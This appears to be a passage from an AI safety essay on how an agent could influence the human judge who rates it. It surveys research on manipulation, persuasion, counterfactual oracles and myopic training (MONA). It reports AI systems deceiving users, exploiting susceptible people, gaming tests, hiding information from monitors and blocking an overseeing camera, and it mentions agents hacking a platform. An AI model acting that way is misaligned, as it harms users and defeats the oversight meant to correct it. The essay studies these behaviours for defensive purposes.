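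The later theorem by Friedl and colleagues about learnable mistakes explains why a capable model would behave this way. But the judge in *Tall Tales* made the same mistakes throughout, because the researchers had built them in and the models could not add to them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed judge with a population of users simulated by other language models, which also rated a chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated conversations and avoid its worst-rated ones.

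In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about habits such as gambling or smoking. Some rated it highly when it encouraged the habit, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat almost everyone else properly. In the main version, each user's profile contained hints about whether that person was easily led. The chatbot also learned to distinguish the groups when they differed only in favourite colour, red for one and blue for the other. When users' opening messages contained no clue, it used the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, though less accurately. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

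Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. A regulator who tested the chatbot on typical users would also have found little wrong. Evans and colleagues foresaw this danger in an AI that lies only to people who know least about a subject.

Real users can produce the same incentive in a milder form. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper, describes a model trained to attract "love" reactions. Because people tended to give these at the end of a conversation, the model learned to say goodbye. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes tried to end conversations that were not over. The model had found a way to get a sign of approval, but there is no indication that it had made users easier to please.

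### Advice that changes a later rating

Another setting in the experiments of Williams and colleagues comes closer to prior influence. An undecided user asks the chatbot whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. The chatbot gives advice, a language model estimates how likely the user is to act on it, and the simulation then determines whether the user does. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and tends to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.

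The chatbot's first reply can therefore raise its later ratings by changing what the user does in between. With training, it learned to omit the drawbacks of the risky choice, and many more users made that choice. In the two-step model, the advice is the action *a*, and the user who has followed it is the judge in a new state, *h*₁(*a*).

The match is incomplete because the users rated how much they liked a reply, not whether a statement was true. The researchers also wrote the link between risky behaviour and higher ratings into the simulation, and they call this part of their setup unrealistic. They preferred to say that the chatbot exploited flaws in the users' feedback, because they thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. They note that the mathematics allows either description.

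In a third setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or a hotel, but they couldn't see that the booking system had failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. To stop the lying, the researchers had another model screen the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but learned to steer people away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

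The screening model missed much of the steering, even though it was supposed to catch all harmful behaviour and its instructions mentioned hidden errors as an example of deception. A rule that detects only false statements has the same problem on a larger scale, because the agent can get approval by changing what the user wants. Other remedies worked unevenly. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour fell only a little even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

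Longer conversations should give a model more chances to influence its judge, but the evidence so far does not show that models use them. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model over whole conversations with a simulated user. A reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, so an early reply could in principle have raised the scores of later ones. The trained model exploited the same patterns as a model trained on single replies.

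Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents coordinated over several days to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What a conversation leaves behind

Prior influence also works only if a conversation changes the judge enough, and for long enough, to affect a later verdict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of such changes in 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again.

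The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But this instruction also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose among at least twelve possible replies. On open-weight models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. An agent that needs a person's signature would have an indirect reason to select replies for their effect on that person, as this system did directly.

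The false claims may have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and adding false claims as a separate factor did not improve the prediction. A model barred from making false claims might therefore keep much of its persuasive power if it could find enough true things to say.

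In a second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or in competitions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After practising against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

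Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An inspector who relied on sensing when the agent was misleading her would have little protection, at least in a fast conversation about matters she could not check.

Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

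How much this fading protects a judge depends on when she gives her verdict. Suppose an inspector's beliefs about a plant shifted as much as the participants' opinions about policy, though they may not. If she was 70% confident before the conversation, she would be 83% confident after it, enough to sign at a threshold of 80%. If she got the form the following year, she would be 72% confident and would refuse, but by then she would probably have had many more conversations with the agent. The participants talked to a stranger for about a quarter of an hour, so these experiments don't show whether the effects of regular contact over months would add up or wear off.

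An AI can also increase people's trust in it. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study, placed more trust in the competence and integrity of a model that affirmed them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a 2026 study, compared four versions of an AI that people consulted on everyday tasks. On average, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. Average trust was highest for the ordinary version, at 4.26, compared with 3.73 for the objective one. An AI may therefore lose goodwill by being objective, but extreme flattery isn't necessarily the best way to gain trust. Neither set of ratings shows that people would then accept a false statement.

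An AI that agrees with people can also change what they believe by changing the evidence they see. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a 2026 paper, models a person who asks an AI for examples to test a guess. The person assumes the examples are typical of the world, but the AI selects ones that fit the guess.

Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule for sets of three different numbers from 1 to 10, listed in ascending order. She gives a 10% probability to a narrow rule, "each number is two more than the last", which 6 sets fit, and 90% to a broad rule, "any ascending numbers", which all 120 sets fit. If she sees a set such as 2, 4, 6 and thinks someone drew it at random from the sets that fit the true rule, it is 20 times as likely under the narrow rule. One such example raises her confidence in that rule from 10% to 69%, and a second raises it to 98%. But both examples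 also fit the broad rule, so it may still be the true one. If it is, and the examples had been drawn at random, the first would have had a 95% chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

This resembles the inspector who receives only favourable reports, except that the AI doesn't need a goal of its own. An AI that merely agrees with people can make them certain of whatever they already suspected. That could help an agent whose judge leans towards approval and hurt one whose judge leans towards rejection.

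### Influence without a plan

Much of this evidence comes from situations researchers constructed. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do when asked, not what they would do to pass an inspection. Williams and colleagues gave no such instruction, but they designed simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on those simulations, say that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Their example supports the claim that the incentive exists, but it doesn't establish that any system changed a judge to get a later statement accepted.

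The results also do not show that the chatbot planned to influence its ratings. Williams and colleagues used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples, and the chatbot learned from every reply in them. Training could therefore reinforce early advice that happened to raise later ratings.

When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying to susceptible users, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for them and rarely stated a harmful motive. Similar rationalisations appeared in the workplace simulation by Taraz and colleagues. In both cases, the written reasoning is not enough to tell whether the model planned what it did.

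Unplanned influence can harm the inspector as much as planned influence, because she approves the same unsafe plant either way. The difference matters more when predicting what a system will do elsewhere. A chatbot that has picked up a few successful habits may fail to influence a new judge who reacts differently, while one that works out how each judge will react could find a new method. Existing experiments give much better evidence of such habits than of that kind of planning.

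### What an experiment would have to measure

A direct test would vary what the agent does before the verdict and keep the final statement the same. Researchers could randomly assign inspectors to different kinds of contact with the agent beforehand, then show all of them the same statements about plants whose condition the researchers knew. Because the plants would not change, any difference between the groups' verdicts would have to come from the inspectors.

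They would need to include both true and false statements. Suppose each group judges 100 of each, with these invented results:

| Earlier contact | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Total accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 | 110 | 150 |
| An honest lesson in inspection | 90 | 15 | 105 | 175 |
| Flattery | 90 | 50 | 140 | 140 |

The lesson and the flattery both raise acceptance of true statements to 90. Only the inspectors' responses to false statements show that the lesson made them better judges and the flattery made them worse. Total approval would be a misleading measure because it falls slightly after the lesson, even though they had become better judges.

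Two recent studies contain parts of such a design. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a control group with people who chatted to either an ordinary model or a more sycophantic one. This separates the effect of talking to any AI from the effect of flattery. The study also measured how certain people were, which could reveal a shift too small to change a decision.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, another 2026 study, compares people's first encounter with a persuader to their last, after it had built up a helpful record. When person and persuader disagreed, the persuader was right 63% of the time in the first encounter and 49% in the last. People had less reason to agree with it at the end, so a simple comparison could have understated the effect of its good record. The researchers controlled for whether the persuader was right.

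These designs measure how influence affects people. To learn whether an AI would use that influence, researchers would have to let the agent choose its own earlier actions and vary what it could gain from them. In one version, the inspector who had dealt with the agent would judge its final statement. In the other, a stranger would judge it, and the agent would know this. If the agent selected favourable reports much more often in the first version, the difference would be explained by its expectation that the same inspector would judge it later. Comparing agents before and after training in both versions would show whether training had produced the behaviour.

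Detecting lasting influence would require many inspectors. Suppose inspectors normally accept a certain false statement 30% of the time, and each gives one verdict. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 220 inspectors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 12.9 percentage points. It needs about 9,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise of 1.9 points, the size of the effect that remained after several months in the 2026 persuasion study. A regulator with a few dozen inspectors could miss an effect of that size, even if it led to several more unsafe approvals a year.

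The comparison also requires inspectors whom the agent has not influenced. They are easy to find when a system is new, but there may be none left after the agent has spent several years supplying the reports, helping write the guidelines and training the recruits.

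## Could the rule refer to a judge the agent cannot reach?

The agent can influence the inspector because it deals with her for months before she signs. A regulator could try to prevent this by relying instead on a verdict she gives before the agent acts, the one she would have given if the agent had never acted, or the one she would give if she had every record and enough time to read them. In the two-step model, each option replaces *h*₁(*a*), the state the agent has put her in, with a state that should not depend on *a*.

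### Ruling before the agent acts

A foresight judgement is a verdict given before an action's effects occur. A hindsight judgement comes afterwards, from people those effects have reached.

Imagine that in January the agent proposes to replace its monthly reports with short summaries, retrain the inspector and restart the plant in June. Under hindsight judgement, she decides in June whether this was a good plan, after reading the summaries and completing the training. Under foresight judgement, she looks in January at a forecast of the whole plan, including her own signature in June, and decides whether to allow it. If *B*(*h*₀) is the set of plans she would allow in her initial state, the agent's problem becomes:

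choose *a* and *s* to maximise *U*(*a*, *s*), subject to: the plan (*a*, *s*) is in *B*(*h*₀).

By the time the agent takes the action *a*, she has already ruled, so the action can't change which plans the rule permits.

The man who devotes his life to paperclips after watching an advertisement is content in hindsight, but he would have refused to watch it if someone had shown him the result beforehand. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please.

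The January inspector still needs a forecast, and perhaps only the agent can produce one. If the agent leaves the two unfavourable reports out of the forecast, it has influenced her before the verdict. Foresight judgement therefore requires a way to elicit what the agent knows about its own plan. Hindsight judgement would be unsafe even with that knowledge. An agent could honestly predict that the June inspector will be satisfied, and be right because the training had lowered her standards.

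### What an earlier judge doesn't know

In January nobody knows what condition the plant will be in by June, so the inspector can't rule on the sentence "this plant is safe to run". She can only approve a way of deciding it later, such as a list of tests and the people who will carry them out. If in March engineers discover a better scan for cracks, her list won't include it.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how much people learn in the meantime and how likely the agent is to influence them. Suppose the January inspector's procedure would judge 80% of statements correctly. An inspector in June would judge 92% correctly if the agent had not influenced her and 60% if it had. The January procedure is then more accurate only if the chance of influence is above 37.5%.

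An earlier judge may also rely on the later one. If the forecast for June is full of unfamiliar equipment and procedures, the January inspector may look for something she understands, such as whether the staff seem satisfied. But the agent can influence the staff, so their satisfaction is a hindsight judgement. She has the same problem if the forecast consists of reports that the staff will write. In the extreme case, the forecast contains only the signed form from June, and she can evaluate only the signature. She would do better with a forecast of pressure readings and camera footage, but these are harder to interpret.

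Supporters of foresight judgement reply that she could decide in advance which influences to accept and shut out the rest, so she wouldn't have to spot manipulation in a forecast. She might approve a course taught by outside engineers, the complete sensor logs and conversations with her colleagues. People make similar choices when they decide how to spend tomorrow and trust themselves to decide sensibly about the day after. On this view, she doesn't need to understand the world as well as the AI does, as long as the AI protects her while she learns at her own pace.

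A list of approved influences on the judge is easier to write than a definition of manipulation, but an approved influence can carry an unapproved one. For example, the list might include her colleagues, who may have been talking to the agent. She would lose their criticism and experience if she stopped listening to them, but as long as she listens, the agent can reach her through them. Supporters of the approach concede that this is difficult, because people's views normally develop through argument and competition with others, some of whom will have AI advisers.

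A regulator could keep the later knowledge by choosing an inspector from another plant, who knows everything people have learned by June but has had no contact with the agent. Christiano and colleagues consider a more ambitious version, in which people in one possible future evaluate another possible future. They warn that the evaluators may want different things from the people whose future they judge.

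### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

The counterfactual judge is the judge as she would have been if the AI had not acted. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply a similar idea to an oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from confinement, and that an ordinary oracle would earn the most reward by giving that answer.

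Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. Usually, the system shuts it down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automated system waits to see what happens, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

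The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I* is 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets the best expected score by giving the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose a plant has an 80% chance of no leaks next month and a 20% chance of five, so the expected number is 1. Answering 1 gives an expected score of −4, while answering 0 gives −5.

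The oracle's reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It therefore does best to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

This is a good way to ask about things that the answer won't affect. To show what happens otherwise, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The first row below is their example, and the others follow from the same formula. The last column shows the forecast that would make itself true:

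| Profit if nobody reads a forecast | Counterfactual oracle's forecast | Profit after people read it | Self-fulfilling forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 | 35 |

During training, the network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody read, but not on the ones people read. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have given the figures in the last column.

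The counterfactual answer is the useful one for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted harm. A plant manager who hears that five leaks will occur if nobody acts can mend the pipes.

The automated system must also be able to measure the answer to the question. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test it whenever an erasure occurs. They also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

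### Verdicts that nobody gives

Unlike a company's profit, which exists whether or not anyone has forecast it, an inspector's verdict exists only if she gives it. To use a counterfactual judge at the plant, the regulator could imitate the erasures by sending a random 5% of the agent's statements, each with the complete file, to an outside inspector whose verdict would be final.

If the agent can't tell which statements will be inspected and can't reach the outside inspector, it can't reduce its chance of exposure below 5%. Penalties for later exposure need a minimum chance like this to work. In the earlier example, any penalty above 170 would then be enough.

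The other 95% of statements have no outside verdict. To apply the counterfactual standard to them, a regulator would have to predict what the outside inspector would have said, probably with a model trained on the verdicts she did give. The agent would then gain by finding statements that the model wrongly predicts she would accept, as the models in *Tall Tales* learned to satisfy a judge that was wrong about fruit.

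Random checks also can't undo earlier influence. An erasure hides one answer, but the agent may already have helped write the guidelines that outside inspectors use. Nobody can collect verdicts from a world in which the agent never existed, because that world never occurs.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning. Nobody would have to hide an answer, but the design depends on that model correctly predicting what would happen if someone did.

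Even a perfect prediction of the counterfactual verdict might be of little use. If the agent operates the only sensors on the pipes, an inspector who had never dealt with it would have no readings and might refuse every restart, safe or not. But if the regulator gives her the readings, the agent can influence her through them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list they consider harmless, such as "yes" and "no". The oracle's reward depends only on its current answer, so it has no reason to spread a harmful message over several. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two such oracles might still combine their answers. If each can send one of 32 messages (5 bits), together they can send one of 1,024. A tick-box marked "safe" would similarly limit what the agent could say on the inspection form, but not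 what it had already put in the file during the previous months.

### A judge with the full record and enough time

An idealised judge is the judge as she would be with full information, plenty of time and no distorting influences. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) proposes a less demanding version that researchers could test. A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions for a question if she has been presented with all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

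"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately doesn't assume that the person draws the right conclusions from this material, reasons well or has unlimited time. If the standard required her to be perfectly rational, someone would have to decide what perfect rationality involves, and developers or regulators could use that decision to impose their own opinions. With the weaker standard, researchers can put people in roughly the right conditions and ask them what they think.

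Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and as manipulative if it does the same to her choices. The speaker's intentions and the literal truth of the statement don't matter. Sending the inspector only the two favourable reports is deceptive by this definition, because the complete file would have left her confidence unchanged.

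A statement can also be deceptive by moving her too far in the right direction. If she starts at 0.30 and would settle at 0.50 in semi-ideal conditions, a statement that moves her to 0.65 leaves her closer to 0.50 than before, but one that moves her to 0.75 leaves her further away.

A rule based on this standard would prevent the agent from gaining by selecting the evidence. Its main drawback is the work needed to apply it. Researchers would have to compare many people's beliefs on many questions at first, after hearing from the AI, and after a long investigation. Tarsney estimates that testing one model would take thousands of hours, and calls this unrealistic on a large scale.

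Tarsney therefore suggests training defensive systems, AI systems that check other systems' statements and add missing context. Developers could reward these systems for bringing people closer to the conclusions that others had reached after sustained inquiry, and would have to gather those conclusions only once for each generation of AI. The regulator would again be relying on a model's prediction of a judge, but Tarsney thinks the defenders would have an advantage. It should be easier to lead people towards what they would believe with more information than away from it, because a misleading system has to hide some facts and keep its story consistent. However, Tarsney adds that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once or twice.

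Semi-ideal conditions also leave the agent some ways to influence the verdict. If only the agent's sensors have detected the crack, the available information doesn't include it. If the agent has spent years adding to the public record, the inspector will study a record it helped create. And if it has persuaded her that small cracks don't matter, she may read the complete file for a month and still approve the plant, because more information and time can correct a mistaken belief about a pipe without changing her standards.

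Even with all the facts, the judge might reach different verdicts depending on how she learned them. The regulator might respond by forbidding only the statements that she would reject however she learned the facts. This would work for clear cases, but it would help an agent that searches through thousands of statements for one that she would accept after learning the facts in one unusual way.

### Truth and the ideal judge in philosophy

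Some philosophers have defined truth by what a suitable judge would accept. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam called truth an idealisation of rational acceptability, meaning that a true statement is one people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. We can approach these conditions but never reach them, as with a frictionless surface.

Putnam later made clear that different statements need different conditions to be judged well. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, quotes the example "there is a chair in my study". Good conditions for judging it include being in the study, having enough light and normal eyesight, and not having been drugged or hypnotized. This list resembles a rule that excludes prior influence on an inspector.

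In 1982 Alvin Plantinga raised an objection to definitions of this kind. Let *Q* be the statement that conditions for judging are ideal. A simplified version of the argument goes:

1. In every possible situation, a statement is true exactly when people would believe it if *Q* held.
2. This applies to *Q* too, so *Q* is true exactly when people would believe *Q* if *Q* held.
3. In any situation where *Q* does hold, *Q* is true, so by step 2 people there believe it.
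4. People would therefore believe *Q* if *Q* held, and by step 2 again, *Q* is true now.

The definition thus implies that conditions are already ideal, which nobody accepts. Plantinga concluded that it also implies that they are ideal in every possible world, and that only someone who believes in God could sensibly hold such a theory.

Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, show that this argument fails if each statement has its own ideal conditions, as Putnam intended. But they find that a similar argument works for the statement "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true," which is true whenever conditions are ideal for judging it. The definition therefore implies that a world without anyone to judge things is impossible.

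Both arguments are instances of what Robert Shope called the conditional fallacy in 1978. The mistake is to define a fact by what would happen under certain conditions, when bringing about those conditions could change the fact. Suppose we say that "nobody is in the control room" is true exactly when an inspector standing in the room would accept it. When the room is empty, the statement is true. But an inspector standing there would reject it, because her presence would make it false, so the definition wrongly counts the statement as false even when the room is empty.

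Wright suggests limiting the principle to cases where someone judges the statement under good conditions. In those cases, the statement is true exactly when she believes it. An inspector in the control room correctly believes that someone is there, so the example no longer causes a problem. But the limited principle doesn't determine whether the room is empty when nobody looks. A regulator who relied on it would have to create good conditions for each verdict instead of imagining them.

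Wright also requires a substantive description of the good conditions. If they are defined only as "whatever it takes" to get the answer right, anyone can accept the principle, because it is almost trivial. A rule that referred to an inspector who could not be wrong would similarly give the regulator no procedure to follow.

Another repair makes the rule refer to judges as they actually are, even when we discuss imaginary situations. If we imagine a world where a drug makes cracked pipes look sound to everyone, the pipes there still count as cracked, because the standard is what real, undrugged people would say. This doesn't help at the plant, because the agent influences the real inspector, and "the inspector as she actually is" refers to her after that influence. The regulator could specify the inspector as she was the day before the agent started work, but that earlier inspector would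 lack the knowledge people have gained since.

The conditional fallacy and prior influence both break the connection between a verdict and the fact it concerns. In the fallacy, consulting the judge can change the fact, whereas at the plant the agent changes the judge and the pipe is cracked whoever inspects it. Wright's repair deals with the first problem but not the second, because an inspector could meet every listed condition after the agent had influenced her in a way the list didn't mention. The philosophers' counterexamples are also mostly unusual statements about judges and their circumstances, while an agent that needs a signature has a reason to look for failures in ordinary statements about pipes.

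The companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example are closer to the philosophers' case, because consulting the oracle changes the profit it forecasts. Statements about the inspector's own feelings are also closer to that case, because the agent can make them true by changing how she feels.

### Who decides what counts as a distortion?

Putnam could rule out hypnosis because almost everyone agrees that it distorts judgement. A two-year working relationship with a persuasive agent is harder to classify. If the inspector now accepts risks she used to refuse, she may have learned that she was too cautious, or the agent may have worn her down.

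Watching what she does won't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy *π*, a complete account of what she would do in every situation:

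*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer who knows a person's policy *π* perfectly still can't work out her reward function *R*. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, so any set of wants fits her behaviour if we make the right assumptions about her mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, as scientists often do, doesn't reveal what she wants. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants nothing and acts mechanically, or that she wants exactly whatever she does. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

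They illustrate the problem with a poker player called Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does. The two explanations give her opposite goals but predict the same move. An observer who could see how she made the decision might tell them apart.

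Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to advertising. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, an AI may conclude that she really likes it. Her behaviour fits that conclusion, but it also fits the view that the advertisement overrode her preferences without changing them. The same two explanations fit an inspector who has become more willing to sign.

An AI that is trying to serve her may gain from leaving the matter uncertain. Suppose satisfying her original wants is worth 10 to the AI if it leaves her alone. It could instead give her a new want that is very easy to satisfy. Satisfying that want would be worth 20 if it counts as genuine, and the AI would still achieve 9.95 on the original ones. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the new want is genuine, changing her has an expected value of 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 9.95, or about 10.05, slightly more than leaving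 her alone.

Asking the inspector whether the agent has distorted her judgement isn't enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's views of their own values changed with something as minor as the order of the questions. They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which cover what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

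This result is about wants, so it matters more for verdicts about what is acceptable than for verdicts about facts. If the inspector believes that a cracked pipe is sound, engineers can show that she is wrong by cutting the pipe open. If she has come to think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion is acceptable, no similar test can show whether she is wrong. Someone has to decide which influences on her view of risk were legitimate, and the agent has a reason to influence that decision too.

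### Deferring to people who develop under protection

Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid settling this question all at once. In their plan, the AI keeps people safe and leaves the difficult decisions to what those people later become. They describe it as a chain of delegates:

1. Someone today considers the possible versions of herself tomorrow, using honest answers from the AI about what happens to each of them. She picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. She might prefer one who had eaten properly to one who had missed a meal, or choose another person altogether.
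2. That delegate picks the next one in the same way.
3. After many steps, the AI predicts which action the final delegate would prefer, and takes it.

Each person in the chain only has to judge whether the next day's conditions are good for thinking and learning, and doesn't have to understand the distant future, so the standard can improve as people do. Each delegate also compares possible futures from outside them, as in foresight judgement.

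But small errors could add up. If each daily choice had an independent 0.1% chance of sending the chain in a bad direction, the chance of at least one such error in a year would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk as essentially unavoidable, since people already shape their future selves through everyday choices. That comparison is fair for someone living an ordinary life, but less so for an inspector whose working day the agent has organised.

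A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online discussion of the plan, explains that the AI isn't meant to replace people's deliberation. People should decide when and how AI takes part in it, without being forced by competitive pressure. Another participant objects that some people truly want to harm others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change this. Protecting such people from influence would also protect their wish to do harm.

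The plan also needs a defence against influences that nobody notices. Christiano and colleagues would again compare a person's possible selves and distrust any that differ from the rest, as with the paperclip advertisement, but they give a case where this goes wrong. Suppose people think clearly only in air close to the normal mixture, and in most other mixtures they slowly lose their judgement without anyone noticing. Those who breathed normal air would then be the exceptions, so the comparison would favour the conclusions of those who had lost their judgement.

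One proposed answer is to give more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived, rather than trust whatever happens by default, because the default may include manipulation by someone else. The normal conditions are fairly clear for air but less clear for an inspector, who has always depended on training and reports that other people chose.

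## Can training remove an agent's reason to influence its judge?

A regulator who can't isolate the inspector from the agent could instead change what the agent gains by influencing her. If a change in the inspector never increases the agent's reward, training gives the agent no reason to cause one, even if it deals with her every day.

### Rewarding each step separately

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive long after it. At the plant, the agent gets a reward of −1 for selecting the two favourable reports and 10 for the signature that follows. Ordinary training credits the selection with the net gain of 9, so the agent learns to do it again. Myopic training credits each step only with its immediate reward, which is −1 for the selection.

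Used alone, myopic training would also discourage ordering spare parts and most other useful preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add a second reward to prevent this. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Before anyone has seen what an action leads to, an overseer estimates how much it will help with the rest of the task, and the agent receives that estimate at once. In state *s*, the agent learns to:

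choose *a* to maximise *r*_I(*s*, *a*) + *r*_A(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training would use the expected sum of all later rewards instead of *r*_A.

Suppose the overseer gives 3 points for sending the inspector evidence about the pipes, and doesn't notice that a file with two reports is incomplete. The complete file earns 3 and the selective one earns 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent sends all four reports. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick, because it gave the selective file no more approval than the complete one. But if the overseer thinks a short, favourable file will get the plant running sooner and gives it 5 points, the selective file earns 5 − 1 = 4 and the agent learns to select reports again.

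### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the reward for the program depended on whether it passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, which a program could pass without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. A model that writes its own tests resembles an agent that helps draft the inspection guidelines.

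In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern, and the monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing nationality.

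The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the run after one box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original work, an ordinarily trained network did this 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA and perfect approval never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

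Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to do either. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer, which is the only kind a plant would have.

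### The overseer has to see the point in advance

MONA requires people to recognise a good action before they see its result, whereas ordinary training only requires them to recognise a good result. The inspector has the same task under foresight judgement, but MONA's overseer faces it at every step. If the agent discovers that lowering the pressure for a week makes cracks easier to find, but the overseer can't see why anyone would do that, the agent gets no approval for it and doesn't learn to do it.

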